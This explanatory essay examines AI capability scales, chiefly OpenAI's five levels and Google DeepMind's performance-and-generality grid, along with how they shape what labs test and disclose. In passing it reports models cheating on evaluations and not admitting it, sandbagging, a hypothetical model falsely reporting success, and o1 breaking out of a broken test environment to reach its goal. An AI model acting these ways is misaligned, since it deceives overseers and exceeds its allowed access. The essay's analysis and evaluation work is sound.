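# How commercial capability levels for AI shape what labs measure and disclose

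## What is a staged capability scale, and who is it written for?

A staged capability scale is an ordered list of named stages that describe how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. The best-known example comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which in July 2024 showed its staff a scale of five levels running from "Chatbots" to "Organizations". Researchers have published their own scales. Companies also speak of a single milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which amounts to a scale with two stages, before and after. Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system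 could meet one definition and fail the other, for instance if it reasoned as well as any person but employers didn't trust it to work unsupervised.

OpenAI planned to share its levels with investors and others outside the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024). The article described them as OpenAI's latest effort to help people understand its thinking about safety and the future of AI, though safety depends on more than the abilities that the levels rank.

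Suppose a coding model solves nine out of ten hard programming tasks, but usually reports that everything works when it fails the tenth. A second model solves seven and reports all three failures. Any scale of ability ranks the first model higher. A bank choosing which one to let change its payment software might well prefer the second, because its engineers would know where to look for the faults. At least two properties matter here, skill and honesty about results, but a single level gives only one number.

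The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, meaning shortcuts to the goal that fell outside the task or broke its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The rate of cheating showed no clear trend as models became more capable. These results come from one family of tests, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed cases, but on this evidence a model's capability level would have been a poor guide to how often it cheated.

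### Capability, propensity and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it to a task and it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or it may be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on a test. A passed test can also mislead if the model found a shortcut.

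A propensity is something a system tends to do in given circumstances, such as cheating on a task or misleading its user. Some propensities amount to deception, which is behaviour that leads people to a false belief about a model's actions, reasoning or abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has an age or gender bias, so it regularly fails to produce the best allocation even though it can.

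Their paper also gives a mathematical reason why propensities sit badly on a ladder. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance that a system succeeds at an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the odds change around b, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

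P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A is a factor that sets the peak to 1. Success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. One of the paper's items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff, $15. A model with too little caution picks the 1% chance of $500, and one with too much takes the certain $10, so both earn less on average. A scale on which higher always means further along fits the first equation, but it doesn't suit a trait whose best value lies somewhere in the middle and shifts from task to task.

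The team then pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four traits. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either alone. The traits included preferences for red over blue and for company, and the researchers had induced them, so the experiment supports the measurement method more than any conclusion about dangerous behaviour. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits and cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the sources that call for considering propensities.

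Autonomy is how far a system acts without human involvement, and whoever deploys the system partly chooses it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing or running code) asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent has the same model, tools and ability in every version of the example, but the user's role changes. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the work and the agent helps when asked. In a middle version, the agent plans and carries out the work but consults the user along the way. In the most autonomous version, the user only watches.

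Usage data point in the same direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top tenth of a percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, whereas one would expect a sharp jump with each new model if capability alone had driven it. These are Anthropic's own figures about one product, and the company calls the length of a stretch an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Still, users' habits seem to account for part of what an outsider would see as the agent's independence.

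Some researchers have replaced the single level with separate ratings. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates an agent's technical ability on one scale and the autonomy an organisation allows it on another. The ability rating informs the autonomy rating but does not determine it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile each agent by rating it separately on autonomy, power to affect its surroundings, complexity of the goals it can pursue, and generality. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

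### Evaluations and system cards

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities, propensities or safeguards (the measures meant to keep it from causing harm). A developer might give a model a thousand programming problems and count the solutions, or give it a chance to mislead a supervisor and see what it does. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that most evaluation so far has been of capabilities. Even capability scores can be hard to interpret. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes a benchmark whose questions require different mixtures of spelling, phonology and causal reasoning, so two models with the same average score could have quite different skills.

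A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations, risks and safeguards. It shows outsiders only the tests that the developer both ran and chose to report. This makes it hard to tell whether a capability scale influences which tests a lab runs or only which results it reports, because a gap in the system card looks the same in either case.

### What an order can and cannot express

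Because level numbers look like quantities, people may do arithmetic with them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens explained the limits of such arithmetic in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He called a scale ordinal if it rests only on ranking, and gave the hardness of minerals as a classic case. An ordinal scale gives an order but no distances, so a step from 1 to 2 need not equal a step from 2 to 3. By his test, a scale is ordinal if its numbers can be replaced with any others that keep the same order without making the scale worse.

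Averages fail that test. If one company has products at levels 1 and 4 and a rival has two products at level 2, their averages are 2.5 and 2, so the first company seems to be ahead. Relabeling levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 5, 6 and 7 preserves the order but changes the averages to 4 and 5, which puts the rival ahead even though the products are the same. Stevens conceded that averaging ranks often leads to fruitful results, but warned that the error grows as the steps between ranks become more unequal.

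A capability scale puts levels in order but has no unit of distance between them. If there is a test for level 2, a lab can legitimately claim that its new model has reached that level and its old one had not, but not that it is two fifths of the way to the top, or that progress has doubled because it climbed two levels this year and one last year. In July 2024, OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the company was at level 1 and on the cusp of level 2, which is a statement about distance. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked how close that put OpenAI to AGI and concluded that there was no way of knowing.

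Even a capability scale that only puts AI systems in order needs an agreed way of deciding which of two systems ranks higher. Minerals, for example, can be ranked by hardness because a harder mineral scratches a softer one.

### Four kinds of scale

Scales that look alike can differ in who wrote them, who reads them and what happens when a system reaches a level.

| Kind | Example | Author | Main audience | Consequence of reaching a level |
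|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial scale | OpenAI's five levels | An AI company | Staff, investors, customers, the public | None in the scale itself |
| Research scale | Google DeepMind's ladder from "emerging" to "superhuman" | Researchers | Other researchers | None in the scale itself |
| Safety threshold | Anthropic's ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds, as of 2025 | An AI company, in its safety policy | Staff, governments, outside experts | Added safeguards or review |
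| Engineering scale | The SAE levels of driving automation | A professional body | Manufacturers and regulators | Rules or oversight can vary by level |

A company writes a commercial scale mainly to describe progress. A safety threshold works as an if-then commitment, in which the company takes certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. One important type, the AI R&D threshold, concerns AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks of this sort in 2025, most of them voluntarily. Engineering scales come from other industries and have a longer record. Besides the driving levels, they include technology readiness levels, which grade how far a technology has come from a basic principle to proven use.

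These categories overlap. Google DeepMind is a company as well as a research laboratory, so its researchers developed their scale in a commercial setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel borrowed the driving levels to grade the autonomy of AI agents in general. A label that has no consequences by itself can gain them if someone writes it into a contract.

### How a scale could affect safety work

A scale might have no effect, since a lab could publish five levels for the press and still test exactly what it would have tested anyway. But a scale could also make a difference in three ways. All three are hypotheses, and each could help safety as easily as harm it.

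A scale may direct attention and budget to whatever it names. If so, tests should cluster around the named capabilities, and the unnamed properties should get less money and fewer staff. Similarly, Feng and colleagues think agent research concentrates on automating tasks partly because the usual benchmarks score only whether tasks are completed accurately without help. The evidence for safety thresholds is more direct. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' tests, reports that Anthropic organised its biological evaluations around ASL-3 and ASL-4. At ASL-3, the tests measure whether a model can help people with little expertise through the core steps of creating a biological threat. But the same concern may explain both the thresholds and the tests, since a company already worried about biological weapons would write a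 threshold about them and also test for them. Naming a danger also doesn't guarantee a test for it, as the same comparison found no evaluations for chemical risk, although Anthropic's policy covered chemical weapons too.

Scales could also shape what outsiders ask for. Investors, journalists and regulators have limited time and little inside knowledge, and a published list gives them ready-made questions. As a small example, Goldman's main complaint about OpenAI's levels was that they did not include AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a benefit, because gradations of autonomy help to decide where oversight is needed, and without them a regulator may hold very different agents to the same standard. The hypothesis predicts that companies will start to publish results in the scale's terms. The hypothesis would look weak if outsiders kept asking for information that no level mentions, such as rates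 of cheating, and got it.

The remaining way a scale can influence labs is through what a company gains or loses when a level is declared. Under the terms that Goldman quoted in 2024, OpenAI's board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. A declaration could therefore have left Microsoft without rights to later systems, whatever the evaluations showed. When a company declares that it has reached a safety threshold, the company itself must provide the safeguards it promised. In either case, a company has a reason to care about the announcement apart from its accuracy. It is much harder to establish whether the company acts on that reason, because outsiders can't distinguish a delay caused by honest doubt about test results from one meant to save money. Contracts and policies can show that the incentive exists, but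 evidence that it affected a decision would have to come from the timing of declarations, from changes in definitions or tests shortly before a declaration was due, or from people who were present when the decision was made.

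## What do OpenAI's five levels say, and can they be tested?

OpenAI's leaders presented the five levels at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported them two days later. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the list. According to NDTV, which republished Bloomberg's article, the company considered it a work in progress, planned to gather feedback from employees, investors and its board, and might adjust the levels. At the same meeting, the leaders demonstrated a research project involving GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models. The company thought the project showed some new skills close to human reasoning, which gave staff a reason to think OpenAI was about to move up the scale.

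Later that month, OpenAI posted on X that it was developing levels to help "us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress", and promised to share more soon (Fanatical Futurist, 2024).

Two versions of the wording are public. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the short definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, and Bloomberg's article describes some of the levels more fully.

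| Level | Name | Short wording, from Axios | Fuller wording, from NDTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Interacts with people in conversational language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Spends several days taking actions for a user |
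| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Comes up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The two versions differ most at levels 3 and 4. A script that sends a reminder email every morning would meet the looser wording of level 3, which only requires taking actions, but not the stricter wording, which requires handling a person's affairs for several days. A search engine would meet the looser wording of level 4 because it aids in invention, but not the stricter wording, which requires coming up with innovations.

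### What would count as reaching each level?

A test needs tasks, a pass mark, someone to judge the results, and conditions such as how much human help the system may have. Altman discussed a good example in January 2025: ARC-AGI, a puzzle challenge meant to reward reasoning over recall. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him saying that its makers had set 85% as a pass and that OpenAI's new system had scored 87.5%. Outsiders had chosen both the puzzles and the pass mark, so others could check the claim. OpenAI attached no comparable test to the five levels when it introduced them.

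Level 1 is the easiest to test. People could chat with a system for half an hour about everyday topics and rate whether its replies made sense. ChatGPT would pass with any reasonable pass mark, but so might a bank's scripted help bot if the topics were narrow enough. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether the bot should count as Level 1.

The fuller wording of level 2 is the most specific on the scale, because it compares the AI with a person who has a doctorate and no tools. It is still unclear whether the AI must match specialists in their own fields or the average person with a doctorate across all fields. The difference matters because a historian and a chemist would do very differently on a chemistry problem. It is also unclear whether the ban on tools applies to the AI. The word "basic" makes the standard even less clear, since basic problems don't usually require a doctorate.

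One candidate for a level 2 test is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. AI Stats, a site that compiles benchmark results, lists scores of 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026 and 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March. If OpenAI had announced in 2024 that level 2 meant 90% on this test, both models would qualify by these scores. Without such an announcement, someone who thinks problem-solving includes noticing a flaw in an experiment can reasonably say that exam scores don't settle whether a model has reached level 2.

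At level 3, "several days" could mean days on the clock or the amount of work that a person does in several days. An agent might finish a week's work in an hour, or spend a whole weekend going round in circles. The missing success rate matters even more, because small error rates add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of work without a serious mistake 98% of the time, and that the hours are independent. Over three eight-hour days, its chance of making no serious mistake is

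0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62

The agent has reached level 3 if the pass mark is 50%, but not if it is 90%. A 90% pass mark would require a success rate of about 99.6% per hour. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, did not expect agents to act reliably until GPT-6, which was two generations away at the time. The Decoder equated that milestone with level 3, although neither version of OpenAI's wording requires reliability.

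Whether a model has reached Level 4 could depend on who judges it. A patent examiner would look for novelty, a journal's referees would also ask whether the result was correct and interesting, and an investor might wait to see whether anyone bought the product. If a model proposes a thousand compounds and a chemist picks out the one that works, the model has clearly aided in invention, but people could also disagree about whether it came up with the innovation. OpenAI didn't say how many inventions are required, so one lucky result might be enough.

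Level 5 is the vaguest level because organisations range from a corner shop to a health ministry. A tester could have an AI system run a small online shop for a year, let people step in only where the law requires a human signature, and compare the shop's profits and customer complaints with those of similar shops. A good result would be little evidence that the same system could run a hospital. The tester would also have to decide how to handle physical work, such as packing parcels.

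Where AGI falls on the scale is just as uncertain. Goldman wondered whether OpenAI would announce it at level 5, at level 4 or at an unlisted level 6. The Decoder equated level 5 with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but a system could outperform people at most paid jobs and still be bad at coordinating those jobs into a working company. Altman said in the January 2025 interview that, for each of the five levels, one could find people who would call it AGI.

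### Are the levels in the right order?

Responding to Bloomberg's report, policy researcher David Manheim objected that the five levels describe different applications or outcomes, not steps on a single path. Many people can act on someone's behalf for days without being able to solve doctorate-level problems, and many grocery stores and taxi companies operate without employing anyone with a PhD. Manheim also saw no reason why AI would have to work independently before it could innovate. As far as anyone knew, OpenAI's next model might be able to innovate but not work alone for several days, or do the work of an organisation but not innovate. He suspected that the levels were mostly a way to market the company's systems as predictable.

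The objection matters because people who hear that a system is at level 4 will assume that it can also do what levels 1 to 3 describe. If the five abilities could appear in any combination, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. A strict ladder allows only six of them: no abilities, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all five. Researchers can test the objection by looking for systems with one of the other 26 profiles.

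Altman has given a reason to expect at least part of the order. In September 2024 he said the most exciting thing about level 2 was that it "enables level three relatively quickly" (quoted in Axios, *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, 2024). This is plausible for language models, because an agent that can't reason about an unexpected error message will soon get stuck. Manheim's examples of people don't refute it, since people may gain practical competence in a different way.

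However, the model that Altman was discussing arguably qualified for two levels at once. He placed o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, at the beginning of level 2, but by the short wording, a system that can take actions is at level 3. In one security test, o1 had to exploit a weakness in software that turned out not to be running. It scanned the network, gained access to the machine hosting the software and found what it needed another way. This was still far from doing several days of work for a user.

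The evidence on levels 3 and 4 comes from 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The article also said it was not yet clear how well Astra could handle advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers were helping their coding agents through much shorter jobs than level 3 seems to describe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully.

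That looks much like Manheim's innovator that can't work alone for several days, but it isn't a clear counterexample. The figures on interventions predate Astra's release, and a researcher may step in because they have changed their mind rather than because the agent is failing. The order of the levels also holds if the short wording is used for both, since Astra can both take actions and aid in invention, but it fails if agents are held to the fuller wording and innovators to the short one. OpenAI never chose between the two versions, so either reading is possible.

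A more general reason to doubt that level 3 must come before level 4 is that a discovery may need only one success among many attempts, provided that someone can recognise it, whereas routine work needs few failures. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them give it a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can reject the incorrect ones. A payroll system that was right 1% of the time would be useless. AI might therefore innovate in mathematics, where checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, before it can do routine work reliably.

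### Does a rough vocabulary need a test?

A defender of the scale could reply that this is too much to expect of it. OpenAI called the levels a work in progress and never presented them as a measuring instrument. People could use them to describe differences that "AGI or not" leaves out. Altman made this case at a symposium in November 2024, saying that OpenAI was now trying to use levels because the yes-or-no question had become "too coarse as we get closer" (quoted in Sun, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*).

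Imprecise levels can still be useful. A customer who hears "agent" learns something that "better chatbot" would not convey, and doctors often use "mild" and "severe" without a precise boundary between them. The order of the levels may also be roughly right, even if some systems don't follow it.

But OpenAI's executives also used the scale to report the company's progress. The post on X mentioned tracking progress as well as categorising it, and Altman said in January 2025 that he hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding on where we are". If the levels are used this way, people need to know what would show that a company hasn't reached one. Otherwise, a company can hardly be wrong when it says it has. Axios raised a similar worry in 2024, that AI companies might only be replacing one vague term with several, since human-level problem-solving could prove as hard to define as AGI.

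### What happened to the levels after 2024?

Altman placed o1 on the scale at T-Mobile's Capital Markets Day, an investor event where he was also promoting a partnership with the phone company. McKay reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* that Altman went through all five levels on stage. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told its staff that it was on the cusp of level 2. In the accounts by McKay and Axios, Altman supported the placement by describing o1's reasoning and didn't cite a test that it had passed. He also told the audience to expect massive improvements over the coming years, so he was using the scale to describe OpenAI's prospects as much as its current product.

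By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman was putting less weight on milestones. He told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" and that what mattered was the continuing exponential growth in what models could do. Sun's article on the interview reprinted his November 2024 remark about levels, so readers could easily mistake it for a new one.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published criteria for the five levels, despite promising to share more, possibly in part because precise definitions are awkward for a company. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, mentions a report that people at OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could complicate a declaration of AGI. At the time, such a declaration still affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The clause that linked the two seems to have ended in April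 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Goldman's single sentence on the debate doesn't connect the paper to the five levels, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

OpenAI set itself a different kind of goal in autumn 2025, when Altman said on a livestream that the company was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is now aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how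 AI is accelerating its own work*, describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

These goals are easier to test than the levels because they have dates, and the intern's definition includes a rough task length and a condition about human direction. OpenAI also published data with the claim. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company noted that its computing power had also grown.

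Most of these figures measure how much the researchers use agents, which doesn't necessarily show how competent the agents are. The more relevant figures are the success rates on tasks of different lengths, which OpenAI says generally rose between January and July. An AI classifier judged those outcomes, and the graphs leave out the cases in which it was uncertain. If agents do worse on tasks whose results are hard to assess, the published rates will be too high. OpenAI also didn't state what success rate a system needed to qualify as an intern. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI both defined success and judged whether it had succeeded.

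OpenAI didn't assign the intern to one of the five levels, and the right level isn't obvious. A system that works through a few days' worth of tasks resembles an agent, and one that helps to develop new AI methods resembles an innovator. *Research acceleration* never mentions the levels, although it is OpenAI's most detailed account of its progress towards automated research. Greg Brockman, the company's president, also went back to the older term "AGI" when Astra came out in September, saying he personally believed OpenAI had reached it. Executives may still use the levels in meetings or talks, but OpenAI seems to have largely dropped them from its public account of its progress.

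The company's latest proposal uses a number instead of named stages. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggest that AI labs use perplexity as a shared measure of progress, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

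perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word when predicting what came next (in practice, models predict fragments of words). Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 1/2 lowers the perplexity to 2.

Perplexity avoids most of the problems with the five levels. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it on an agreed text, without having to decide what counts as an innovator. But a customer or regulator who learns that a model's perplexity has fallen from 4 to 3.8 can't tell from that what the model can now do. OpenAI hasn't proposed where to set the first threshold, but wants it to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That would need a separate test, because two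 models could predict text equally well and differ in how easy they are to monitor.

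## How do scales written by researchers differ?

OpenAI introduced its five levels without a test. Researchers who write scales usually try to supply at least part of a test by naming the people to compare an AI system with or the abilities to examine. The best-known attempt, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Eight Google DeepMind researchers published it in November 2023, eight months before OpenAI's leaders presented their levels to staff.

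They began with nine earlier definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, and drew six principles from them:

1. Define AGI by what a system can do, not by how it does it. A system needn't be conscious or think like a person.
2. Measure both performance and generality. A chatbot that will attempt any task but often gets its sums wrong is general without performing well enough.
3. Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but don't require physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help.
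4. Count potential, not deployment. A system that could do an accountant's work qualifies even if the law doesn't let it.
5. Use tasks that people value in real life, even when those are harder to score automatically. Psychologists call this ecological validity.
6. Describe stages along a path instead of a single endpoint. The model here was the SAE scale for driving automation.

OpenAI's charter does well on the first principle but less well on the fourth, because a system seems to produce economic value only when somebody uses it. Morris and colleagues also pointed out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price.

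### The grid of performance and generality

The resulting grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online piecework done by people |
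| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

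"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a tester would compare a system's English essays only with those of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it achieves on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI overall. A revision from September 2025 keeps that assessment, so the "None yet" entries can't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

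The grid helps explain why people who agree about what a system can do can disagree about whether it is AGI. Two researchers argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, which corresponds to Emerging on this scale. Most earlier definitions fit Competent best, and OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional. A company that announces "AGI" could therefore mean any of these three levels.

### Placing an uneven model

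Imagine a model with the scores below. Each number is the percentile it reaches among adults who have the skill.

| Task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Writing a short program | 99 |
| Solving algebra problems | 99 |
| Translating a letter | 95 |
| Summarising a report | 93 |
| Writing a short essay | 92 |
| Answering history questions | 91 |
| Reading a chart | 60 |
| Planning a week of deliveries | 55 |
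| Learning a card game from its rules | 30 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 |

If "most" means k tasks out of ten, the k-th highest score determines the level. With six out of ten, that score is 91 and the model is Expert. With eight, it is 55 and the model is Competent. With nine, it is 30 and the model is Emerging, assuming it still does at least as well as an unskilled person on its weaker tasks.

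The choice of tasks also affects a model's level. Suppose the tester replaces chart reading and delivery planning with correcting spelling and drafting emails, where the model scores 96 and 94. Under the eight-out-of-ten rule, the model rises from Competent to Expert, although the model itself hasn't changed. The choice of comparison group could also change the level, since a model that translates better than 95% of bilingual adults might beat far fewer professional translators.

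Morris and colleagues anticipated most of this. They thought the required share would be very high but probably not 100%, and left the exact figure to later research. They also left open whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. If they were, the imaginary model would be Emerging whatever "most" meant. Morris and colleagues don't propose a benchmark, but they say one should be a "living" collection to which testers keep adding tasks. They say it should probably include tests of dangerous abilities such as deception, even though publishing those tests could help people build such abilities.

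Their most practical suggestion is that documentation should give a model's mixture of performance levels. The ten scores above show the weakness at asking for help, which the word "Expert" would leave out.

### Fixing the abilities in advance

Fixing the list of tasks in advance is one way to stop testers from choosing convenient ones. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

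GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Both models got 0 for storing new information in long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website, and OpenAI has since replaced both.

Adding up the scores lets points for mathematics replace missing points for memory, a problem the grid mostly avoids. On the grid, each task either reaches the threshold or doesn't, so a high algebra score can't make up for failing to learn a card game. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. The equal weights are also a choice. Under a geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, GPT-5 would get zero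 overall because it scores zero on memory.

They add that a strong ability can hide a weak one. A model with no lasting memory can seem to remember a project if its users paste the whole history into every prompt, but this becomes expensive and eventually fails on work that builds up over weeks. Similarly, a search tool can make up for unreliable recall.

The score also doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. The paper defines several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer a virus capable of causing a pandemic. A system might be able to do this with an overall score well below 100%.

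Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris, argued in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that earlier efforts covered too little of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

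A tester would give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that a model can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. This produces a profile with ten positions, each with a margin of uncertainty, which are not combined into a total score or a claim that the system outperforms people at "most" things. A system that falls below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with at least some real-world work.

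The human sample is different from the one in the 2023 grid. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill being tested. Most people with a high-school diploma can't program, so a mediocre programmer would rank near the top of that sample but around the middle among programmers. The same system could therefore be at the 95th percentile by the 2026 method and only Competent by the 2023 one.

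The two teams also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think search hides poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would usually test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the human participants the same ones, though they concede that a history quiz taken with internet access measures searching more than remembering. Neither approach is obviously wrong, since a psychologist may want to know what the model remembers, while an employer will mostly care whether the answer is right.

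The 2026 framework is still a plan. Its three published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the team found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The team also left propensities, such as a willingness to take risks, out of the ten faculties, though it calls them critical to decisions about deployment.

### Profiles that don't form a ladder

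Even a perfect account of what a system can do wouldn't describe what it is in a position to affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give that a rating of its own in their agent profiles, under the name "efficacy". They also object to the two columns in the DeepMind grid. As *Defining AI Agents* explains, they treat generality as a matter of degree, based on how many different kinds of task an agent has mastered. Each of their four scales runs from 0 to 5, and they applied them to four systems:

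| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 in every column, so it can reasonably be ranked higher. But the Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy and lower on generality. Only three of the six pairs of systems have a clear order. Ranking all four would require deciding how much generality a unit of autonomy is worth, which can't be worked out from the scores.

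Efficacy depends on how much control an agent has over its environment and what kind of environment it is. An agent with limited control over physical objects gets a 3, the same as one with complete control of a simulation. The grades are rough judgments, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call for better ways to measure all four properties. Still, their approach captures differences that an ability score would miss. A financial program that recommends trades and one that executes them could run on the same model, but the second can lose a customer's savings before anyone reviews its decisions.

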